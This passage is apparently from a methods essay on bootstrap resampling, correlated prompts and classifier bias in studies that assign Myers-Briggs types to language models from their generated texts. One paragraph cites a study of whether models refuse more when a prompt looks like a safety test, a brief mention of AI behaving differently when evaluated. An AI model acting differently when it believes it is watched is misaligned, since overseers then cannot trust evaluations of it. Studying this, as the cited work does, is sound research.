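A modest share can therefore go with strong evidence about the model. If d = 0.1 in a pool of 4,500, the pool mean is 6.7 standard errors above the threshold, and nearly every new pool of that size would also have its mean on the J side. Yet only 76% of sets of 50 get a J, and the rest get a P. Anyone who reads that 76% as the researcher's confidence that the model leans towards J will badly underestimate that confidence.

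Drawing sets larger than the pool can lead to the opposite mistake. Hesterberg describes drawing samples of 200 from an original sample of 100 as a way to answer a "what-if" question about how precise the result would be with 200 observations. The answer may help someone plan a study, but the precision is hypothetical. If a researcher draws sets of 200 from 50 texts whose mean is 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold, J gets a share of 92%. But the mean of the 50 texts is only 0.7 standard errors above the threshold, so the model's true mean could easily be below it.

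Small resamples are also useful for a reason unrelated to a classifier's input format. Shao (1994), in *Bootstrap sample size in nonregular cases*, found that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for statistics that do not change smoothly with the data, even when there is plenty of data. Resamples much smaller than the original sample give the right answer for these statistics. Bickel and colleagues tested one example on simulated data by calculating a lower confidence bound for the smallest value a distribution can produce. The bound should have been correct 90% of the time. With 100 observations, it was correct 75% of the time using the ordinary bootstrap and 87% using resamples of 16.

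A label that flips at a threshold is another statistic of this kind. If a model is exactly on the threshold, half of the sets of 50 texts should be labeled J. When the sets are drawn from a pool of 50 texts, the share labeled J could be any percentage, but it would be between 42% and 58% for 95% of pools of 4,500. Drawing small sets from a large pool is therefore statistically sound, even when the classifier's input format is the only reason for doing it.

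### The connection with bagging

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) introduced *bagging*, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which combines results from resampled data. Breiman resampled the training data 50 times, trained a decision tree on each resample, and combined the 50 trees' predictions by vote. On seven datasets, this produced between 20% and 47% fewer errors than a single tree.

Bagging resamples the data that a classifier learns from, whereas a personality study resamples the texts that an already trained classifier reads. In both cases, a yes-or-no decision depends on which items happen to be in the sample. Breiman's analysis is based on the probability that a predictor trained on a random sample will choose a given class, and the label share is the equivalent for a trained classifier reading a random set of texts.

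Bagging can improve predictions even though resampling adds no information, as Bühlmann and Yu's threshold example shows. A single decision jumps from 0 to 1 as the sample mean crosses the threshold, so a tiny change in the data can reverse it. Averaging the decisions from many resamples replaces the jump with a smooth curve that is near 0.5 when the sample mean is close to the threshold and near 0 or 1 when it is far away. When the true mean is exactly on the threshold, the variance falls from 1/4 to 1/12. The benefit shrinks as the true mean moves away, and averaging reduces the mean squared error only within about 2.3 standard errors of the threshold.

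A single yes-or-no decision discards the distance between the sample mean and the threshold, and averaging the decisions over many resamples recovers some of it. An average score already keeps that information, and Bühlmann and Yu note that bagging a sample mean returns the same mean. A researcher whose classifier returns an average score can therefore calculate it once for the whole pool, and needs resampling only to estimate how much it would vary.

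Breiman also found that voting can make a poor classifier worse. If a random set yields the correct letter only 40% of the time, the incorrect letter will nearly always win a vote among many sets. Taking the most frequent label therefore reduces errors only when the correct label is the most likely.

### Choosing the settings

**Set size.** In bagging, the researcher can choose the resample size that gives the best predictions. Bühlmann's *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods* suggests half the data as a good default when drawing without replacement. Half of a pool of 4,500 texts is 2,250, far more than a classifier trained on 50 posts at a time has learned to handle. For that classifier, the set size m should be 50, because a change in the label at m = 10 or m = 200 might come from the unfamiliar number of texts.

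All m texts must also fit in the classifier's input window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Fifty texts of 200 tokens each total 10,000 tokens. A classifier based on Llama 2, with its 4,096-token window, would fit only about 20 of them. Some software cuts off the excess without warning, so the researcher would be using m = 20 while reporting m = 50. For d = 0.1, that would lower the share from 76% to 67%. Counting the tokens in the longest sets before classifying is enough to rule this out.

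Comparisons between models or conditions need the same m, and preferably texts of similar length, since 50 essays contain much more evidence than 50 tweets. If one model writes longer replies than another, its set averages may vary less and its shares may be more extreme for that reason alone.

Bühlmann notes that the number of resamples affects only the accuracy of the calculation, and gives 50 or 100 as common choices for bagging. If a label's share is p and there are B draws, the standard error from the draws is √(p(1 − p)/B). At a share of 50%, this is 5 percentage points for 100 draws and 1 point for 2,500.

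An error of five points is too large when two labels have similar shares. Suppose INFJ has a true share of 48% in a pool and INFP has 45%. INFP would still have the larger share in more than a third of runs of 100 draws, and in about 6% of runs of 2,500 draws. More draws would show which type is more common for this pool, but not which is more common for the model, because a new pool of 4,500 posts would also reverse the order more than a third of the time.

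Statisticians disagree about how many resamples are enough. According to Hesterberg, Efron advised in 1993 that 200, or even 25, would do for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval, because further resamples hardly reduce the total error once the error from the original sample is included. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because resampling now takes little computing time and two people analysing the same data shouldn't get noticeably different answers.

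Hesterberg's advice suits statistics that take microseconds to calculate. With a language model as the classifier, 10,000 sets of 50 mean processing 500,000 texts, compared with 125,000 for 2,500 sets and 5,000 for 100 sets. Around 2,500 draws is a sensible target if the classifier takes little compute. Otherwise, 1,000 draws achieve most of the possible gain with a pool of 4,500, and the remaining compute is better used to generate more texts.

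Whether texts are drawn with or without replacement matters mainly when the pool is small. With sets of m = 50 texts from a pool of n = 4,500, only about 24% of sets contain a repeat, and drawing without replacement changes a share of 76.0% to 76.1%. With a pool of 100 texts, the same share is 76% with replacement and 84% without. With a pool of 50, the share without replacement is 100%, because every set contains the whole pool.

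Bickel and colleagues note that one advantage of drawing without replacement is that resamples never contain duplicates that a real sample would not have. This could matter for a language model that reads a whole set, since it might treat a repeated tweet as a sign of a repetitive writer. Drawing each set without replacement avoids this problem and has no drawback when the pool is large.

Another option is to shuffle the pool and divide it into sets that don't overlap. A pool of 4,500 texts gives 90 sets of 50. If the texts are independent, the 90 labels are too, and the ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion covers both the noise in the pool and the noise from dividing it. For a share of 76%, the standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 5.4 points for 100 random sets. It is lower because the non-overlapping sets use every text exactly once. Random draws become more accurate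 at about 200 sets, and with thousands of sets their standard error approaches its minimum of 3.3 points.

Non-overlapping sets are therefore a good choice when each classification is expensive. But as Bickel and colleagues note, the result depends on one arbitrary division of the data, and the pool has to be large enough to give a reasonable number of sets. In one of their simulations, which divided 400 observations into only ten sets of 40, the typical error in an upper confidence bound was 0.28, compared with 0.08 for resampling with replacement.

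Most classifiers calculate a score or probability before they choose a label. Researchers should save it for every set, because scores show how far a pool is from the threshold more precisely than the same number of labels. Matching the precision of 100 scores takes about 157 labels when the pool is right on the threshold, and about 1,400 when one letter has a share of 99%. If all 100 sets get the same label, researchers can't tell from the count whether the pool is 0.5 or 2 standard deviations from the threshold, though the average score would be four times as far from it in the second case.

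Saving the scores is unlikely to change which label comes out on top. Breiman compared voting with averaging the class probabilities on all his classification datasets, and the error rates were practically identical. But the scores do show whether the top label led by a little or a lot, and whether a difference between two conditions is large or is a small one that happens to cross the threshold.

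For ChatGPT's posts, a useful summary would give the share of each type that came up, the share of each of the four letters, and the mean and standard deviation of the score on each dimension. It would also state n, m and B. A reader could then see how close the posts' scores were to the cutoff between J and P.

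## Collecting and resampling texts that are not independent

The ranges calculated for J's share assume that the texts in a pool are independent, but the texts are often related. Several may answer the same prompt, describe the same news event, or follow the same template (a fixed wording with a slot for the subject). Related texts partly repeat one another's information, so a pool of them contains less information than the same number of independent texts. A bootstrap that draws texts one at a time treats them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

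### How alike repeated replies are

A prompt determines much of a model's reply. Almost any model will write something sympathetic about a flood and something upbeat about a music festival. If the classifier treats sympathy as a sign of F, ten tweets about one flood push the label towards F ten times, although the researcher has seen the model respond to only one event.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions, with 30 answers per model to each question at temperature 1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between embeddings. Two answers by one model to the same question were 0.101 apart on average, compared with 0.895 for two answers picked at random from the whole collection. Answers by different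 models to the same question were 0.176 apart, so most of the resemblance comes from the question. Emotional tone, which a personality classifier is more likely to pick up, followed the same pattern, with an average distance of 0.062 between one model's answers to the same question and 0.325 between random pairs. Each model's answers also seem to be getting more alike, since 22 measures of the variation among them changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, and 17 of those fell.

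Embedding similarity gives only a rough indication of how similar the classifier's scores are, which is what matters for resampling. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that one model's replies to the same prompt typically have an average similarity above 0.8, even at temperature 2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 even when the two replies express different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, which weakens the case that models have run out of ideas. But replies that resemble each other because they share a prompt are still not independent, so the problem for resampling remains.

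A low temperature increases this resemblance more in some models than in others. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that the self-similarity of one fine-tuned model's stories rose from 76.9 to 99.2 as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2. The other models' scores barely changed, probably because their later training had concentrated the probabilities so heavily that temperature had little effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), such training reduced the diversity of a model's output by 62%, while lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 without that training reduced it by 11% on average. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style. Raising the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to get independent texts from a chat model.

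### What a correlated pool is worth

Suppose a classifier gives every text in a pool a score. Some of the variation in the scores lies between prompts, because some prompts bring out higher scores than others, and the rest lies between replies to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation ρ is the first part as a fraction of the total:

ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

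Replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts when ρ is 0, but they all get the same score when ρ is 1, so a second reply adds no information.

With k replies to each prompt, correlation multiplies the variance of the pool's mean score by

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The formula follows from adding up the scores for the k replies to one prompt. The variance of this sum consists of k variances, one for each reply, and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Independent replies would contribute only the k variances, and dividing the variance of the sum by their total gives 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Leslie Kish introduced this ratio, called the design effect, in the 1960s for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for a language model's repeated answers to one question.

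Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. With 450 prompts, 10 replies each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 4,500 texts are as informative as about 818 independent ones. The standard error of the pool mean rises from 0.015 to 0.035 standard deviations of a single text. Using this larger error in the formula for label shares, with sets of 50 and a true share of 76%, widens the range for 95% of pools from 69–82% to about 59–88%.

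More replies to the same prompts would hardly help. With 100 replies to each prompt, the pool would have 45,000 texts but be worth only 891 independent ones, and more replies could never raise that number above 450/ρ, or 900. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times on one benchmark, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

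The value of ρ depends on what the score measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 replies per model to each version. Their figures imply that, within a single model, ρ is about 0.82 for the originality of the ideas but only 0.31 for the number of ideas in the same replies. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) measured whether replies to questions such as "who is the best estate agent in Warsaw" named a person. With 20 replies to each of 120 prompts, ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones. A researcher who wants ρ for extraversion therefore has to estimate it from extraversion scores, and may need a different value for each of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions.

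### Which texts belong together

Song and colleagues probably collected one comment per tweet from each model, which avoids correlation between replies to the same prompt. But their 5,000 comments covered only ten topics, or about 500 per topic. With groups this large, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. If comments on the same topic had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 26, and the 5,000 comments would provide about as much information as 193 independent ones.

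Whether that calculation applies depends on the claim. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, suggests asking whether the texts are a sample from something larger or everything the researcher wants to describe. If Song and colleagues had wanted to describe only how a model comments on these ten topics, the topics would be fixed, and the variation between them would add no uncertainty. But their conclusion was about how models comment in general, so the ten topics are a sample, and the uncertainty estimate should account for the variation between them.

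The same reasoning applies to events and templates. If five news summaries describe one election and the researcher wants to generalise to other news, all the texts about that election belong in one group. As a rule, the group should be the largest unit that could have been different if someone had repeated the study.

### Resampling whole groups

A *cluster bootstrap* treats each group as a single item. For a pool grouped by prompt, the steps are:

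1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original pool.
2. Keep all the replies to each drawn prompt. If a prompt comes up twice, include its replies twice.
3. Calculate the result of interest, such as a mean score or label share.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, usually 1,000 times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

A *hierarchical bootstrap* adds a stage after step 2. For each drawn prompt, it resamples that prompt's replies with replacement, keeping the number of replies the same.

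The hierarchical version imitates more fully how the data arose, because someone who repeated the study would get different prompts and different replies to each one. But it counts the variation between replies twice. Prompt averages already differ partly because each comes from a few particular replies, and resampling prompts captures that. Resampling the replies then adds the same variation again. With 450 prompts, 10 replies each and ρ = 0.5, this makes the standard error only about 4% too large. With three replies per prompt and ρ = 0.11, it is about 22% too large.

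Either method can change an interval a lot or hardly at all. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models using 1,200 comparisons between research proposals, in 200 groups of six, with each group sharing background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons left the ranking unchanged and made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.05 to 0.12.

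Sometimes each text belongs to two groups at once, for instance when a researcher uses every template with every news event. Resampling only the templates then leaves out the variation between events. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had this problem with 53 people who asked language models overlapping sets of exam questions. Ding resampled people and then questions within each person, and ran a second bootstrap that resampled the questions instead. All twelve correlations of interest stayed above zero in the second analysis, so the main finding did not depend on which group was resampled. Running both analyses is a reasonable check, although neither gives an interval that covers both sources of variation.

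### A simulation with nested texts

Anglin used simulated data, where the right answer is known, to test how accurately these methods estimate a text classifier's performance when each person contributes several texts. For a language model, the prompts correspond to the people and the replies to their texts.

The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The probability that the classifier labeled a text correctly varied from person to person, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a ρ of about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, 1,000 at each size, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. Anglin then used each method to compute a 95% interval from every sample and recorded the method's *coverage*, the fraction of its intervals that contained the true value. Coverage should be 95%.

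Methods that treated the texts as independent did badly. With about 30 texts per person, a standard formula for independent texts had only about 65% coverage. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap that resampled single texts averaged around 92% coverage, which shows that the harm is modest when groups are small.

The ordinary cluster bootstrap's coverage was also too low. With 30 texts per person, it never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Part of the problem is accuracy close to 100%. If the classifier labels every text in a small sample correctly, every resample also shows perfect accuracy, and the interval has zero width.

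Anglin's correction adds one imaginary person with two texts, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, before resampling. Some resamples then contain an error even if the real data have none. With 20 people and 30 texts per person, coverage was 91.7% for the corrected cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the corrected hierarchical bootstrap. A formula that used the effective sample size and adjusted for the small number of people also reached 94.7%. With three texts per person, the corrected cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary.

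Anglin therefore recommends the corrected cluster bootstrap when people contribute about three texts each. When they contribute more, Anglin recommends the adjusted formula, or the corrected hierarchical bootstrap if the statistic has no such formula.

The hierarchical bootstrap may have done well with 30 texts partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. In that simulation, counting the variation between texts twice widens the interval by about 10%, and a cluster bootstrap with 20 groups gives an interval that is too narrow by about the same amount. With hundreds of prompts, the cluster bootstrap's interval is almost wide enough, so it is the better default for a large pool. Anglin also simulated only one level of correlation and one level of accuracy, so the exact coverage figures will not carry over to label shares.

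The imaginary-person correction is easy to adapt if the classifier labels texts one at a time, since the researcher can add an imaginary prompt with one J reply and one P reply. A classifier that reads 50 texts together needs actual texts, so the correction doesn't transfer directly.

### Too few groups

Grouping texts correctly can leave a researcher with very few groups. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied why small language models, early in training, complete certain sentences with the wrong name. They replaced the output of selected components with an average and measured how much the model's preference for the right name improved. The test sentences came from only three templates for three of the models and four templates for the other. They computed intervals by resampling templates and then sentences within each template. Because these intervals rested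 on so few templates, Dahiya and Blondin also reported intervals from resampling only the sentences.

When only the sentences were resampled, all four models' improvements on the stricter of two measures were clearly above zero. When the templates were resampled too, the intervals for two of the models included zero. In a related experiment with six to eight templates, resampling templates made the intervals 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide.

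Even the wider intervals may be too narrow. With three templates, a cluster bootstrap draws three times with replacement, which gives 27 equally likely sequences. One of these is the lowest-scoring template three times, and another is the highest-scoring template three times. Each makes up 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest template average to the highest. If each template is independently as likely to fall above the true average as below it, all three will fall on the same side in a quarter of studies, and the 95% interval will contain the true average only 75% of the time. Resampling the sentences as well widens the interval somewhat, but adds no information about other templates.

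Twenty groups are better, but still not many. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested whether models refuse more requests when a prompt looks like a safety test. Each model gave 840 replies, but to only 20 underlying requests. For one comparison of refusals, a standard formula gave a p-value of 0.050 and a cluster bootstrap gave 0.062. For a comparison involving rarer, harmful replies, the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, even though 99.5% of resamples showed an effect in the same direction. Burnat and Davidson treat 20 groups as barely enough for the formula, and based their main results on a simpler test that compares each request with itself.

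With few groups, it is safer to calculate one average per group and use a *t* interval, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between groups from so few of them. The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors becomes 2.09 for 20 groups, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. An interval based on three templates will often be too wide to be useful, because three templates provide so little evidence about others. The alternative is to report the label share for each template separately and make no claim about other templates. Measuring how much the template matters requires testing other prompts, so it can't be done with a pool from a single template, like each of Song and colleagues' pools.

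### Building sets for the classifier

A classifier that reads 50 texts at a time complicates the cluster bootstrap, because it adds a second kind of drawing that is easy to confuse with the first. The share is calculated from randomly drawn sets of texts, and drawing prompts shows how much that share would vary between pools.

Building each set from whole prompts, for example five prompts with all ten of their replies, is simpler but changes the share itself. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 texts in such a set carry only about as much information as nine independent texts, so the share of J in the running example falls from 76% to 62%. A reader would mistake this drop for a weaker preference, although only the make-up of the sets has changed.

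The two steps should stay separate:

1. Draw 450 prompts with replacement from the 450 in the pool, and keep all their replies. This makes a new pool of 4,500 texts.
2. Draw B sets of 50 single texts from the new pool, classify them, and calculate the label share.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, and see how much the share varies.

For a hierarchical bootstrap, the researcher also resamples the replies to each prompt at the end of step 1.

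This takes a lot of computation, since a thousand new pools with 100 sets each require the classifier to read five million texts. Noise from drawing the sets also adds to the variance of the shares, but subtracting p(1 − p)/B removes this excess. If the classifier can score single texts and its score for a set is roughly their average, the researcher can use much less computation by scoring every text once, recalculating the pool's mean and standard deviation for each resample of prompts, and converting them into a share with the formula.

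A third option is to divide the pool into sets that don't overlap. This works with any classifier and needs only 90 classifications. The researcher divides the 450 prompts at random into nine groups of 50. Within each group, the first set contains the first reply to every prompt, the second set contains the second reply, and so on up to the tenth, so no set contains two replies to the same prompt. The average of the nine group shares is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by 3 (the square root of 9) is its standard error.

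In the example, that standard error would be about 8.7 points, compared with 8.8 for 100 random sets from the same pool, of which the pool alone contributes 7.7. The simpler design is no less precise, although nine groups give only a rough estimate of the error and require a *t* multiplier of 2.31.

### More prompts or more replies

For a fixed number of texts, collecting one reply per prompt gives the most precise estimate. The table compares the precision of different ways to divide 4,500 texts among prompts. The last column gives the range that contains J's share in 95% of pools when the true share is 76%.

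| Prompts × replies | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Range of J's share at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 × 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 69% to 82% |
| 2,250 × 2 | 4,091 | 3,000 | 68% to 83% |
| 450 × 10 | 2,368 | 818 | 59% to 88% |
| 100 × 45 | 833 | 196 | 39% to 96% |
| 10 × 450 | 98 | 20 | 1% to over 99% |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same answer for a different statistic, assuming that new prompts are available and require no extra resources. In Anglin's similar example for people, which has 400 texts, ρ = 0.1 and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

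New prompts do sometimes cost extra, because someone has to write or check them. If preparing a prompt costs as much as generating c replies, the best number of replies per prompt is about

k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With c = 20, this gives two replies per prompt when ρ is 0.82, four or five when ρ is 0.5, and 13 when ρ is 0.1. Prompts made from news summaries or collected tweets are easy to produce, so the result for them is usually one reply per prompt.

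Haase and colleagues stress that if two prompts produce different results, a researcher with only one reply to each can't tell whether the prompts differ or the model just happened to pick different words. This is a serious problem for a study that compares particular prompts, but not for one that estimates a share across all of them. However, data with one reply per prompt contain no information about ρ. A sensible compromise is to collect one reply to most prompts and a second reply to a random 300 or so. Three hundred pairs would estimate a ρ of 0.5 to within about 0.09. The second replies can stay out of the main pool so that every prompt counts equally.

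The extra prompts also have to differ from one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts in every benchmark it examined formed clusters with similar meanings. In four sets of prompts that test models' resistance to attacks, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. A researcher with 4,500 news summaries should therefore check how many separate events they describe, and spend any remaining budget on events and topics that the pool doesn't yet cover.

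## Classifier errors that resampling does not remove

A researcher can collect 4,500 replies to 4,500 unrelated prompts, draw thousands of sets, and still report the wrong label, because the classifier may misread the model's style in every set. Drawing 100 sets, as Song and colleagues did, reduces classifier errors only if they vary from set to set.

### When a majority vote helps

If a classifier picked the right letter for 60% of sets and its errors were independent across sets, the majority vote over 101 sets would be right about 98% of the time.

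However, all the sets from one pool contain texts by the same model, and the same classifier labels them. A misreading of the model's style, such as taking its exclamation marks for extraversion, will therefore recur in nearly every set, and the mistakes will be far from independent. An accuracy of 60% across many writers could come from any of these patterns:

| Sets that the classifier labels correctly | Writers whose majority label is right |
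|---|---|
| 60% of every writer's sets | 98% |
| All sets from 60% of writers, none from the others | 60% |
| 90% of sets from half the writers, 30% from the other half | 50% |

With the pattern in the last row, voting lowers accuracy. A single set has a 60% chance of giving the right letter, but the majority vote is right for only half the writers. For the other half, voting makes a usually wrong label almost always wrong. Breiman found the same effect when bagging poor classifiers.

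Song and colleagues' classifier got the full type right for 81.0% of the people in its final test. The dataset has only 50 posts per person, enough for exactly one set, so the classifier might get 81% of each person's sets right, or it might get every set right for 81% of people and none for the rest. For a single language model, the proportion of correctly labelled sets could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Measuring how often mistakes repeat for the same person would take several hundred posts from each of many people whose types are known.

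A repeated mistake can also make a label look steadier. Suppose a model's posts average 0.1 standard deviations on the J side of the threshold, so that 76% of sets of 50 should get a J. If the classifier scores every post by this model 0.3 standard deviations too far toward P, the average appears to be 0.2 on the P side, and 92% of sets get a P. With sets of 200, 99.8% get a P.

The design effect, which measures how much information related texts lose by repeating one another, also applies to votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. If errors on different sets from one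 writer had the same correlation, 101 sets would be worth 2.5 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 2.6.

### Type names in the training data

The Kaggle forum data used to train many Myers-Briggs classifiers, including Song and colleagues', is a likely source of repeated mistakes. The forum's members know their own types and often mention them, so a classifier can learn that people who write "INFP" a lot are usually INFPs. This is *data leakage*, in which the input reveals the answer. It raises accuracy on other posts from the forum but does not help with texts that never mention types.

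Choong and Varathan (2021), in *Predicting judging-perceiving of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in online social forum*, measured how much type names in the text helped classifiers predict J or P, the dimension that earlier classifiers had predicted least accurately. They trained the same kinds of classifier on the original dataset and on a copy without the 16 type names. Their best classifier was right for 81.7% of people with the names and 66.3% without them. Always answering P would have been right for 60.4% of people, only 5.9 percentage points below the classifier without the names.

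Choong and Varathan also trained classifiers on counts of word categories, such as words about work or leisure. These counts ignore type names, so removing the names from the posts barely changed one classifier's score, which fell from 57.4% to 57.1%. Of the five earlier studies of this dataset that they compared, only one mentioned removing the type names.

Accuracy might also fall just because the classifier has fewer words to work with. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, tested this with three versions of the dataset. The first was unchanged. In the second, they replaced every type name and related abbreviation, 1.6% of all words, with a symbol for an unknown word. In the third, they replaced the same proportion of words at random. They split the posts into passages of up to 256 words and fine-tuned BERT, an older language model often used for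 classification, on each version.

For each dimension, the table gives the accuracy and then the AUC (area under the curve). For E or I, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random introvert's text a higher introversion score than a random extravert's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Always choosing the more common letter can raise a classifier's accuracy but not its AUC.

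| Dimension | Original posts | Type names masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| E or I | 83.4%, 0.739 | 76.4%, 0.596 | 83.7%, 0.729 |
| S or N | 88.8%, 0.735 | 86.2%, 0.565 | 87.8%, 0.751 |
| T or F | 81.8%, 0.816 | 74.8%, 0.744 | 81.5%, 0.814 |
| J or P | 75.7%, 0.743 | 63.1%, 0.600 | 75.0%, 0.731 |

Masking random words made almost no difference, so the drop in the middle column comes from the missing type names. On three of the four dimensions, the AUC's margin above chance shrank by about 60% to 70%. Accuracy shows less of this drop because the classes are uneven. An accuracy of 76.4% for E or I is about what a classifier would get by calling everyone an introvert. For S or N, an accuracy of 86.2% with an AUC of 0.565 means the classifier was mostly choosing the more common letter.

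Classification as T or F lost the smallest share of its margin, under a quarter. Words such as "feel" and "love" still pointed to F, and "logic" and "argument" to T, as the theory predicts. But Saeteros and colleagues caution that forum members may describe themselves in words borrowed from the names of their types.

The masking was also incomplete. Codes such as "7w6", from another personality system called the Enneagram, still helped to predict extraversion. So did the mask symbol itself, presumably because extraverts on the forum mentioned types more often. Without these clues, accuracy would probably have been lower still. Some clues contain no code. For example, one of the two sample entries that Song and colleagues print, written by an INTJ, includes "2% still means about 1/50 people", which seems to be about how rare the type is.

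Song and colleagues do not mention removing type names. Their classifier was right about J or P for 90.0% of people, well above the best result Choong and Varathan got, even when they left the names in. Their model, Llama 2, is much larger than BERT and may detect real signs of personality that BERT misses. It also received all 50 posts together, so a single mention of the writer's type could have revealed the answer. Tweets about the news rarely contain such mentions.

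With type names masked, BERT would get the full type right about 31% of the time if its errors on the four dimensions were independent, compared with 21.1% for always answering INFP. Song and colleagues' classifier probably does better than BERT, but its accuracy on text without type names could be far below 81.0%.

### From forum posts to machine-written tweets

Even a classifier with no leakage could misjudge the personality expressed in a language model's tweets, because it was trained on human writing from a different genre. People write differently on forums than on Twitter, and the classifier may mistake these differences for differences in personality.

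For *Why Is MBTI Personality Detection from Texts a Difficult Task?*, Štajner and Yenikent (2021) hired a psychologist and a computational linguist, trained them for six months, and had them infer the types of 96 Twitter users from ten tweets each. The guidelines listed exclamation marks and words like "really" as signs of extraversion, and informal writing with grammar mistakes as a sign of P. But this style is so common on Twitter that judging by it alone would have made most users look like extraverts and Ps. The linguist found too little evidence to choose between J and P for 59% of the users, and the psychologist for 33%. Most classifiers cannot decline to answer, so when a text gives little evidence, the letter they assign may depend on its genre.

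Machine-written tweets may cause the opposite mistake. Chat models usually write grammatically, and the same guidelines list formal, structured writing as a sign of J. Six of the eight top labels that Song and colleagues reported for language models end in J, although only about 40% of the people in the training data are Js. The models' grammar could be part of the reason, though two of the Llama models were labeled P based on their comments, which were presumably just as grammatical.

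Topic can have a similar effect. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) proposes that personality classifiers treat direct, command-like sentences, common in technical documentation, as a sign of extraversion. If so, a model would look more extraverted when it explains how to install a printer than when it discusses a novel. This is still a hypothesis, but a researcher can test it on a classifier by having one model write about both subjects.

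*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-written text, found that texts by language models closely resemble one another, while human texts vary much more and lie some distance from them. A personality classifier trained on human writing may therefore have seen little text like a language model's. If the cluster of model texts happens to fall on one side of the classifier's threshold, nearly every resampled set will get the same letter.

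The similarity of the texts makes this problem worse, because the share of sets that get each label depends on how many standard deviations the pool's mean score is from the threshold. If one pool's scores vary half as much as another's, the same classifier error shifts its mean by twice as many standard deviations. For a pool whose mean is 0.1 standard deviations on the wrong side, halving the spread would raise the wrong letter's share from 76% to 92% in sets of 50 texts.

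Changing only the style of a text can remove signs of who wrote it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish human-written texts. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the originals. But the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and text type. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting strengthens patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppresses others. A classifier that relies on style may therefore be responding to habits that many language models share.

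### Language models as raters

Many newer studies use a general-purpose language model to rate personality instead of training a classifier. This avoids training on the Kaggle data, but the model can have consistent biases of its own.

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each Big Five trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Describing the traits in the prompt produced fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to label a trait as present. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Newer models may be more accurate, but resampling would not remove a bias towards "present" from any model, because the bias affects every resampled set of texts.

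Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards the more common answer. In the Reddit data, for example, "not extraverted" is correct for about 80% of the texts. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting *recall* for each class, which here means the fraction of extraverted texts and the fraction of non-extraverted texts that the rater labels correctly.

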